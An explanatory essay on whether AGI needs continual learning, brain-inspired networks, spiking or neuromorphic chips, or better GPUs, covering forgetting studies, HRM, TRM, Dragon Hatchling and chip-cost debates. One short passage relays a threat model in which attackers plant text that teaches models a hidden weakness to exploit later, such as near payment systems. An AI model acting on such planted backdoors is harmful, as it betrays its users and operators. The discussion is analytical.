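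Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue against relying on notes. He imagines a model trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model would have to work through all of this in one pass through its layers, write a single token, and then start again with the same weights. Its own notes wouldn't help, because it couldn't understand them any better than the textbooks.

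One commenter replied that the model could first write an explanation of matrices suited to how it reads. On later passes, its early layers could turn that explanation into a compact representation in the KV cache, which the model could use to understand eigenvectors. The cache would then substitute for weight changes, and RL could train the model to write explanations it can use.

The commenter is right in principle, because a transformer with enough intermediate tokens can run any program, including a learning algorithm. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that a real model would learn such a roundabout method. When he wrote, nobody had done the experiment with linear algebra.

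A model may also have less to learn on the job than a person does. Byrnes himself says that someone who had read 2 billion lines of code, about 100 years of reading day and night, could do an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new. The same commenter suggested that AI research might be similar, because existing fields supply most of the concepts it needs.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* likewise doubts that continual learning is necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new area more efficiently than a language model, but the model can still produce new insights in that area. Byrnes cites mathematicians who say that models haven't produced useful new concepts. Models now prove results that mathematicians have long sought, but a new proof doesn't necessarily introduce a new concept.

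### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers could instead keep training the model after release. The classic obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on something new changes weights that older skills depend on, and the model loses those skills.

O'Neill and colleagues measured this by teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. At rank 16, the thin matrices for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix have 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% of the full matrix's 16.8 million. The researchers merged each change into the model before teaching it the next fact.

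The final model answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly when every fact was taught by repeating one statement in two formats. That figure rose to 46% when each fact was taught with 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

In a further test, the model learned one fact and then ten more. How the first fact was taught had little effect on how well the model retained it, but how the later facts were taught had a large effect. The model answered about 8% of questions about the first fact correctly when the later training was repetitive and 46% when it was varied.

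The forgotten facts had not entirely disappeared. Training on a fact raises the log-probability the model gives to a sentence stating it. In cases where the model later failed every question about a fact after repetitive training, a median of 69% of that increase remained. Later training therefore seems to have damaged the model's ability to use these facts more than the stored facts themselves.

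Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trace much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. Forgetting was concentrated in the embeddings of tokens that rarely appeared in the new data. This makes sense, because cross-entropy training lowers the score of every token that didn't come next. If a token never appears in the new data, training keeps lowering its score and never raises it.

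A one-line change to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% in seven of eight settings; the eighth was unstable. The models had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and they learned the new material as well as they did without the change. Combining the change with *replay*, which mixes in old training data, reduced forgetting by 80% in a Qwen model learning Korean.

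It isn't clear whether larger models forget less. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system for updating a model from feedback while people use it, cites a finding that larger language models forget more. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites a finding that wider networks forget less. It adds that labs already train large models in several stages on very different data, which would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Both findings could be correct, since a larger model also has more to forget.

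Preventing forgetting is only part of the problem. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, argue that the real aim is for a model to become more competent as the world changes. Someone who knows a hundred mathematical concepts learns the next one faster, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* calls this kind of cumulative learning the weakest point of current language models. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, LoRA works for small updates but can't handle larger skills.

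### Layers that train themselves while reading

Some researchers put the learning inside the network, so that reading a text changes some of its weights. In *test-time training* (TTT), a layer's memory is a small model with weights W, and every token is a training example. For each token, the layer:

1. computes a key k, a value v and a query q;
2. uses W to predict v from k, with an error of ½‖Wk − v‖²;
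3. changes W by one step of gradient descent on that error;
4. applies the new W to q, which gives the layer's output.

If the memory is a single matrix, the third step is

W ← W − β(Wk − v)kᵀ

This is the delta rule again, so the Gated DeltaNet layers in recent Qwen models already do a simple form of test-time training.

TTT can also use a small neural network as the memory, which can store more complicated relationships than a matrix can. In 2024, its developers tested models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. These roughly matched transformers, and their predictions kept improving with more preceding text, whereas Mamba's stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens.

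Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, adds momentum and decay:

Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇loss

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

M is the memory's weights, and S is the change to them at each token. A token that the memory already predicts well has a small gradient and changes the weights little, while a surprising token changes them a lot. Because S carries over part of the previous change, a surprising token keeps changing the weights at later tokens. With η = 0.5, a change of 8 adds 4 at the next token, then 2, then 1. The factor 1 − α gradually clears old material. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, and the design could find facts in texts of more than 2 million tokens.

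In the same group's Nested Learning, from 2025, parts of a network learn at different speeds. In its test model, Hope, some weights change at every token, others change only after longer stretches of text, and the slowest change only in ordinary training. One theory in neuroscience similarly holds that the hippocampus stores a memory quickly and the cortex absorbs it gradually. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests. Titans scored nearly the same, and a transformer of that size scored about 52%.

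These results are promising, but Hope is about 2,000 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The fast weights also normally reset with each new text. A developer could save them, but a fixed-size memory would eventually suffer the same interference as any other recurrent layer. All three designs train by gradient descent on GPUs and predict the next token, so they fit the recipe reading.

### Whether any leading model learns in use

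As of December 2026, no leading lab has announced a general model that keeps updating its own weights as people use it, but some experiments come close. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that in November, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights. They also gave it graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it.

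In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Both experiments show that a model can make a useful edit, but neither tested whether a model can make thousands of edits that don't undo each other, as continual learning requires.

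The Japanese company Sakana has trained a network that reads a document and immediately produces a LoRA adapter for it, with no separate training run. A commenter on Byrnes's post cited this as progress towards continual learning. Byrnes replied that it doesn't meet his definition, which requires that a system be able to keep building new knowledge on top of old.

Labs also have reasons to keep weights fixed even if they could update them safely. Separate weights for each user would be expensive to store and run, and a lab can't fully test a model that changes after the test. Goedecke adds that an attacker could plant text that teaches many models a hidden weakness, then wait until one of them gets access to something valuable, such as a payment system. The lack of continual learning in products is therefore only weak evidence that it can't be done.

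Patel, who did much to popularise the objection, now predicts that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

### How much data a person needs

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has usually heard fewer than 100 million. Olmo 3's 6 trillion training tokens come to about 4.5 trillion words, or 45,000 times as many.

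The gap looks even larger in driving. A reporter for Transformer qualified for a Florida licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, about 130,000 times as far. But a teenager starts lessons after years of seeing, moving and judging distances, so the 50 hours are more like fine-tuning than training from scratch.

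The senses supply far more data than speech does. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in more bytes through the eyes than a language model's training text contains. Visual data can't fully explain how children learn language, though, because blind children also learn to speak.

Evolution also contributes. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, or roughly 775 megabytes at two bits each, while the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes. The genome therefore has little room for knowledge, but it can specify a good learning procedure and some helpful biases, such as newborns' preference for face-like patterns. This supports Byrnes's claim that the brain's algorithm has a short description. The algorithm could still be hard to find, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it.

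BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from 100 million words of text, or from 10 million in a stricter category. On some of the contest's language tests, the first winner, a modified transformer, beat models trained on trillions of words. A transformer can therefore learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, though no entry has come near a 13-year-old's general reasoning. In 2024, no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines. Entries that used more computation in training tended to score higher.

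That last result fits a different explanation of the brain's efficiency: the brain does far more computing for each word it hears. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimates that 10¹⁴ operations per second would be more than enough to match the brain. Over 13 years, that is about 4 × 10²² operations, or 4 × 10¹⁴ for each of 100 million words. Training a 7-billion-parameter transformer takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, or 6 per parameter. The brain would be doing about 7,000 times as much computing per word, although most of its activity has nothing to do with language.

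The brain is also a very large network, with about 100 trillion synapses, and Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach the same loss. A lab might therefore bring a model's data needs closer to a person's by training a much larger model on less text. So far labs have had little reason to try, because text has been cheaper than computing.

More computing power alone probably won't enable models to learn well from little data. Byrnes estimates that a human brain does less than a seventh as much computation in its first 13 years as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, yet GPT-3 was much worse at thinking than a 13-year-old. Training repeatedly on the same text also brings diminishing returns, because the model starts to memorise it. Diffusion models trained this way eventually did better than autoregressive ones, which suggests that the training method matters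 when data is scarce.

### New methods, brains and GPUs

If AGI needs lasting learning from few examples, researchers have to find a better way to update models after release, but that doesn't mean the method must copy the brain. Varied training examples, replay and changes to the optimizer all reduce forgetting, and engineers can combine them without knowing how the cortex works.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes two approaches. A system could write notes, retrieve them when needed, and later train on them to move the knowledge into its weights. In that case, the remaining obstacles may be mostly cost and engineering. Alternatively, researchers may have to remove the sharp boundary between learning in context and learning in the weights, since natural intelligence has no such boundary. Nested Learning is an early attempt to do this, and it runs on GPUs.

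Even a close copy of the brain's algorithm might not need new chips. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He estimated that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, despite its 100 trillion synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, and the card has 24 gigabytes of memory. The card can also do about 8 × 10¹³ 32-bit operations per second, close to his estimate for the brain, and more at lower precision.

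If Byrnes is right about the algorithm, the first AGI will learn mainly from its own experience instead of by predicting human text. It could still train on GPUs, but the recipe reading would be false. The recipe reading is true if continued training of an autoregressive model is enough, in which case the labs only have to keep applying the recipe after release.

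## Networks and chips modelled on neurons

Byrnes wants to copy the brain's learning algorithm but expects ordinary chips to run it. Other researchers copy other features of the brain, so "brain-inspired" can refer to several different things:

- *Wiring*: how groups of neurons connect, and how fast each group works.
- *Local learning*: a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Ordinary training uses *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the final error to every weight in the network.
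- *Spikes*: neurons send brief pulses and are silent the rest of the time.
- *Hardware*: chips that store memory beside the circuits that use it, as the brain does.

Ordinary deep learning is already loosely brain-inspired, since its units descend from a model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. The prediction is therefore best read as meaning that AGI does not need to imitate the brain more closely than this. Several of the designs below also generate one token at a time and train on GPUs, so the recipe reading would still be true if AGI were based on them.

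### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Higher areas of the cortex work on longer timescales than lower ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, imitated this with a network called HRM, which has a fast module for details and a slow module for planning. Each has its own memory, and x is the puzzle:

fast ← F(fast + slow + x)

slow ← G(fast + slow)

The fast module runs twice, then the slow module runs once, and this cycle repeats once. The network then outputs an answer. It can go through this process up to 16 times, each time continuing from where it stopped. Each module has four layers, so a full run applies 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers in sequence, although the model has only 27 million parameters.

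The main test was ARC-AGI-1, which is related to the puzzle games that GPT-6 Astra played but is older and easier. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two attempts. HRM scored 40.3% after training on about 1,000 puzzles, while o3-mini-high, a much larger OpenAI reasoning model, scored 34.5%.

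HRM also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples, while the chain-of-thought models in the comparison solved none. Wang, Li and colleagues describe HRM's Sudoku results as nearly perfect, but reaching that accuracy took 3.8 million training puzzles.

They also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent directions a group of neurons varies in:

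PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance in one direction. Four directions with a variance of 1 each give a PR of 16/4 = 4, while a single direction with a variance of 4 gives 16/16 = 1. HRM's two modules had nearly equal PRs before training. After training, the slow module had a PR of 90 and the fast module 30, a ratio of about 3, compared with about 2.25 between high and low areas of the mouse cortex. The researchers acknowledge that this resemblance doesn't show that the hierarchy causes HRM's good scores.

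### Where HRM's scores come from

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested that directly. HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which is impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The analysts replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the method. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's score, even though HRM used more computation.

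Repeated refinement mattered much more. Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using refinement during training. A model trained this way scored over 15 points higher even when it had only one pass to answer.

HRM also learned less from its other training puzzles than its score suggests. Before the test, it trained on the example pairs of the puzzles it would be tested on, but not on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. During the test, HRM received a new grid and an identification number for the puzzle, but not the example pairs. It had to store the rule for that number in its weights during training, so it couldn't be used on a puzzle that was missing from its training data.

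Such models can be narrow. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an HRM trained on 9 × 9 Sudoku grids solved 64% of hard 9 × 9 puzzles but none of the much easier 4 × 4 ones.

The transformer in ARC Prize's comparison kept the refinement loop, so the result counts against the two-speed hierarchy but not against recurrence. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that HRM and simpler recurrent transformers improved their answers over 16 steps, while a plain transformer didn't. Looped transformers already provide this kind of recurrence without being modelled on the cortex.

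### A smaller network without the biology

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) removed the biological parts of HRM and got better results. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one two-layer network. It keeps a current answer, y, and working notes, z. The network updates z six times, uses it to improve y, and repeats.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved. The "plain transformer" has HRM's size and training data but answers in one pass.

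| Test | Plain transformer | HRM | TRM with attention | TRM without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku | 0 | 55.0 | 74.7 | 87.4 |
| Hard mazes | 0 | 74.5 | 85.3 | 0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 29.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 2.4 |

The largest single gain on Sudoku came from dropping a supposedly brain-like feature. HRM's training sends the error back through only the last step of each module, partly because a brain is unlikely to store a full record of its past activity. TRM trained with a similar shortcut scored 56.5%. Sending the error back through a whole round of updates raised the score to 87.4%. Splitting the network in two, as in HRM, lowered it to 82.4%.

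Attention helped on the larger grids and hurt on Sudoku, where a layer with a fixed weight for every pair of cells was enough. Neither version is autoregressive, because both fill in the whole grid at once. Both are puzzle solvers with no language, and a Go program can also be tiny compared with a language model, so their small size is little evidence of how small an AGI could be.

In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted HRM to language. They trained a billion-parameter version in 46 hours on 16 GPUs, for about $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, where the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 65.8%, and 56.2% on a maths test where Olmo 3 scored 40.0%.

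Much of this improvement didn't come from the architecture. An ordinary transformer trained with the same amount of computation scored 40.6% on MMLU. Training it to predict only the answers in question-and-answer data, and letting it read each question in both directions, raised that to 53.2%. Switching to HRM added the last 7.6 points. A transformer with 3 billion parameters and the same training budget reached 56.7%, 4 points below HRM. Some of the training answers were synthetic, and the $1,500 doesn't include the cost of the models that wrote them.

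HRM-Text is trained on GPUs, generates its answers one token at a time and uses softmax attention in both modules. If a model of this kind reached AGI, the recipe reading would be true and the no-transformer reading would be false.

### Dragon Hatchling

The company Pathway has gone further in imitating neurons. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a language model, BDH, whose working memory consists of connections between neuron-like units. It follows the rule of *Hebbian learning*, often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together":

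σ(i, j) ← σ(i, j) + Y(i) · X(j)

Here σ(i, j) is the strength of the connection from unit i to unit j, and Y(i) and X(j) are their activities. If the activities are 1 and 0.5, the connection gains 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If unit i is later active at 2, it passes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to unit j. So after a text has linked two ideas, one can bring up the other.

This is the same running sum that linear attention uses, with the units' activities in place of keys and values. Kosowski and colleagues note this link and argue that it connects the transformer to the brain. However, the local rule controls only the temporary memory, while backpropagation sets the permanent weights, as in other language models.

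BDH differs from earlier linear attention mainly in scale and sparsity. A version with 25 million parameters has 32,768 units, and typically about 5% of them are active for a given token. Its working memory is about as large as its set of parameters.

The paper also describes a version with spiking neurons, but all the experiments used one designed for GPUs. With 10 million to 1 billion parameters, that version roughly matched transformers of GPT-2's design on language and translation when trained on the same data. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it is a fairly weak baseline. BDH has no softmax attention, predicts the next token and trains on GPUs. If it led to AGI, all three readings of the prediction would be true, and the only dispute would be whether the design was too brain-like to count.

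### BDH-CQ and the claim of an eleventfold saving

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes Pathway's next system, a model with 150 million parameters that appeared in August 2026. The model reads the example pairs of an ARC puzzle into its recurrent memory, then works on the new grid in repeated internal steps and writes out only the answer. Unlike HRM, it doesn't train on the puzzles it will be tested on, so it has to learn each rule from the puzzle's example pairs.

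BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5%. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on one GPU, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle. OpenAI then cut its prices by 80%, equivalent to $0.008 per puzzle. The claim that BDH-CQ costs an eleventh as much is based on this lower price.

That ratio overstates BDH-CQ's cost advantage, because Pathway's figure is the cost of renting the hardware, while OpenAI's is the retail price of a general model that can also write essays and code. Elsewhere in the paper, Engdahl and colleagues give a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for the standard setting, with the same score of 118, which would make Luna only three times as expensive.

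A better comparison is with another small model built for the same puzzles. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a transformer with 75 million parameters solved about 76% of the same public set. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one GPU. At $3 an hour, that is about 3 cents per puzzle. This includes training, which Pathway's figure leaves out. BDH-CQ is probably still cheaper to run once trained, but the transformer solved more than twice as many puzzles with half as many parameters.

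The best general models score far higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Specialised systems have also improved. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that this year's winning contest entry, which can run offline, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. HRM and TRM score below 10% on that test, and Pathway hasn't yet published a score for BDH-CQ.

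Engdahl and colleagues tested what their model could learn from examples. It learned new colour codes and got all 96 test grids right. After seeing examples of two to four bars sorted by height, it sorted up to five almost without error, but with eight bars it got only 1 of 24 right. In another set of puzzles, each puzzle had three grids that followed the same rule. The model solved 78% of the grids but only 59% of the puzzles, whereas someone who had understood the rule would usually get all three grids right.

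The researchers also say that BDH-CQ scales like a transformer between 1 billion and 600 billion parameters, but they give no measurements and keep the exact update rules secret. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, replicated the ARC-AGI-1 result. His replication supports the score but not the claim about scaling.

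### How a spiking neuron works

Most spiking networks use the *leaky integrate-and-fire* rule. A neuron keeps a voltage, V, which leaks away over time and rises with new input:

V ← λV + input

When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets V to 0. If λ is 0.8, the threshold is 1, and the input is 0.4 at every step, the voltage goes to 0.4, 0.72, 0.976 and 1.18, so the neuron fires on the fourth step. If the input is 0.15, the voltage levels off at 0.75 and the neuron never fires.

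Spikes can save energy in two ways. A spike is either present or absent, so the receiving neuron only has to add a weight, not multiply. And when there is no spike, the neuron has nothing to add. If 5% of a neuron's 1,000 inputs spike, it does 50 additions instead of 1,000 multiplications and additions. But a single spike carries little information. If the network needs ten time steps to convey what an ordinary network conveys in one, the count rises to 500 additions, and much of the saving is lost.

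GPUs also usually process the zeros from silent neurons like any other values, so a spiking network may save little energy unless it runs on a different kind of chip.

Spikes make training harder too. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the output. If a change raises the voltage from 0.72 to 0.73, the neuron still doesn't fire, so the output is the same and the gradient is zero. At the threshold the output jumps, so the gradient doesn't exist. The usual remedy is a *surrogate gradient*: the network uses real spikes to compute its answer, but training replaces the jump with a smooth slope when calculating gradients. This works reasonably well, but the slope is an approximation, and its errors can build up over many layers and time steps.

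Another option is to train an ordinary network and convert it into a spiking one. An activity of 0.6, for instance, can become six spikes in ten steps. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used roughly this method for SpikingBrain, released in 2025. They started from an existing transformer, replaced its full attention with layers that need less computation, trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, and then encoded its activity as spikes. The models have 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, and the researchers report results comparable to those of open transformers.

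About 69% of the values in the smaller model's spike code are zero, which would save energy on a chip that could skip them. The researchers also report that the model starts answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times as fast as a standard transformer. This speedup comes from attention layers that need less computation, and would be available without spikes. SpikingBrain is an autoregressive model trained on GPUs, so if it supports either side, it supports the recipe reading.

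### Neuromorphic chips

A *neuromorphic* chip computes in many small cores, each with its own memory, and the cores communicate only when a neuron fires. This avoids much of the traffic to and from distant memory that slows GPUs when they generate text.

Intel's Loihi 2 chip, from 2021, can simulate up to a million neurons and 120 million connections. In 2025, researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to run on it. In preliminary results, the model produced text up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small GPU, using about half the energy, which is a useful gain for a phone or a robot. But the model was trained on GPUs, so the experiment doesn't show that neuromorphic chips can train a language model.

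The other difficulty is capacity. If every parameter needs one connection, a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 58 Loihi 2 chips, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take more than 23,000. Intel's largest Loihi 2 system has 1,152. Engineers could build bigger systems, but traffic between the chips would use up part of the energy that neuromorphic hardware is meant to save. No neuromorphic system has trained a language model close to the size of the leading ones.

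### The brain's 20 watts

Supporters of neuromorphic computing often point out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. This proves that general intelligence is physically possible on very little power. It doesn't show that AGI can't be built from GPUs, though some supporters conclude that it does.

If an AGI needed 100 kilowatts to do the work of one person, it would use 5,000 times as much power as a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $10 an hour, which is still less than most skilled workers cost. If it needed a gigawatt, the electricity would cost $100,000 an hour, and the design would be unaffordable. The argument therefore depends on how much power an AGI on GPUs would use, which can't be estimated from the brain's 20 watts.

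Training adds to a model's total energy use. A brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years. A training run that drew 100 megawatts for 100 days would use 240,000 megawatt-hours, enough for about 46,000 brains. But a developer can copy a trained model, whereas every person has to learn from scratch. With a million copies in use, the training energy is 0.24 megawatt-hours per copy, about a twentieth of what a brain uses in those 30 years.

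It also isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the chips, because nobody knows how many operations per second are needed to match a brain. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ are enough, which is about a tenth of what an H100 can do. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain, so by that estimate it uses only about 3.5 times as much energy per operation, and most of the brain's advantage must come from a better algorithm, which could run on GPUs. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second instead, the chip uses about 3,500 times as much energy per operation, and better hardware matters much more.

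A battery-powered robot can't run a 100-kilowatt computer, so neuromorphic chips could become important in robots even if the first AGI runs in a data centre. Labs could also run short of electricity before they reach AGI, in which case a more efficient chip might determine which lab gets there first. But brain-like chips would be necessary only if GPUs fell short even with all the power the labs could buy.

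## Whether GPUs will stop improving, and what optical processors offer

How far AI can advance on GPUs depends partly on how much GPUs will improve. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a post on his blog, Tim Dettmers (2025) argued that they won't get meaningfully better. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2, and is known for methods for running language models with fewer bits per number.

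### The case that GPUs have peaked

The argument starts from the physical layout of a chip, which has to bring two numbers together before it can combine them. As transistors shrink, combining numbers becomes more efficient much faster than moving them does. In Dettmers's example, a designer could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations per second, but memory couldn't supply numbers fast enough to make that speed useful.

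He thinks that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, chipmakers have relied on features that each help only once, such as 16-bit arithmetic, special units for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5, so the chip fetches a quarter as many bytes. Chipmakers can't halve the number of bits many more times, because a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values.

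Each equal step in a model's performance takes several times as much computing as the one before. While chips improved exponentially, labs could pay for this with slowly growing budgets, but if chips stop improving, the budgets will have to grow exponentially. In December 2025, Dettmers therefore gave scaling one or perhaps two more years. He expected better engineering of whole racks of GPUs to stop producing gains in 2026 or 2027.

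His conclusion that AGI will never happen also depends on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He doesn't recommend a different architecture, since he considers the transformer close to physically optimal. If he is right, that counts against both the recipe reading and the no-transformer reading.

### What the unused capacity is worth

Dan Fu, who leads GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply the same month. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that labs waste most of the capacity they already have. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often used only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and chips running models for users often operate at less than 10%.

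If engineers raised the 20% to 60%, the same chips would do three times as much training. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a threefold gain covers about eight months of growth, and it could not be repeated because no chip can exceed 100%.

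The low figure for answering users partly supports Dettmers, because memory speed is the main limit on a model that generates one token at a time. Better software can recover some of the idle capacity, but the rest will stay idle until memory gets faster.

Fu also argued that the models of 2025 had been trained on old hardware and that much larger clusters were coming. This has held up well. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has kept rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Progress has been linear while resources have grown exponentially, as Dettmers described, but it has continued.

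### Better chips and more money

Epoch AI also estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). It measures performance as a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip gets no credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

On paper, GPUs did not peak in 2018. Their performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, which may help explain why GPU progress seemed to be ending, but it then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. One of these, the GB200, offers about 2.7 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 from 2020.

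These are peak speeds, though, and leave out memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers chips released from 2007 to 2025. 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, but memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8%, doubling about every nine years. The paper's per-chip growth rates imply 127 times as much arithmetic after ten years but only about 8 times as much bandwidth.

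This is good evidence for the part of Dettmers's argument about memory, but Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a single curve to all the years, so their averages can't show what changed after 2018. The latest chips have also done better than the trend, since memory bandwidth grew about as fast as 16-bit arithmetic speed between the H100 and the newer B200.

Performance per watt has grown faster than performance per dollar. For the best GPU of each year, 16-bit operations per watt rose by 55.4% a year. These chips' power draw rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025, but their speed grew far more.

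The price of a GPU also includes NVIDIA's profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers more than three times as much performance per dollar as the GB200, partly because Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturers and the GB200 at what NVIDIA charges its customers. Competition could make computing cheaper even if chips stopped improving.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and the sales figures don't yet include NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin.

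More than half of this growth seems to come from spending. In Epoch AI's price data, buyers spent about $15.5 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, adjusted for inflation. That is 3.9 times as much money, and each dollar bought 2.6 times as much performance, so the total rose about tenfold. (This is faster than 2.5 times a year, because the period and the measure of performance are slightly different.)

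Spending can't keep growing like this for long. The cost of training a leading model rises about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a $1 billion run today would be followed by a $43 billion run in three years. If chips stopped improving and labs still wanted five times as much computing each year, the later run would cost $125 billion. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page showed the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

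The efficiency of running models has improved faster than the chips themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, so each unit of computing supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This fits both Fu's view that peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to what a system can do and Dettmers's forecast, which allowed for rack-level gains until 2026 or 2027.

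Dettmers gave scaling one or two more years. A year later it continues, and his claim about 2018 looks wrong. His worry about cost is more serious. If budgets reach their limit before anyone builds an AGI, the recipe could fall short because nobody can afford to scale it far enough. Progress will then depend much more on better algorithms and on better, cheaper chips, which several companies hope to build using light.

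### How light multiplies a matrix

An optical processor multiplies a vector by a matrix, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Suppose the vector is (0.8, 0.5) and one row of the matrix is (0.5, 0.2). Two lamps shine at 80% and 50% of full brightness. Each beam passes through a filter, or *modulator*, that lets through a share of the light equal to the matching number in the row. The beams come out at 0.4 and 0.1, and a detector that catches both reads their sum, 0.5, which is the product of that row and the vector.

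For a matrix with a hundred rows, lenses can spread each beam across a hundred modulators, and a hundred detectors read all the results at once. Brightness can't be negative, so the processor can use one set of modulators for positive weights and another for negative ones, then subtract the second set's readings from the first's.

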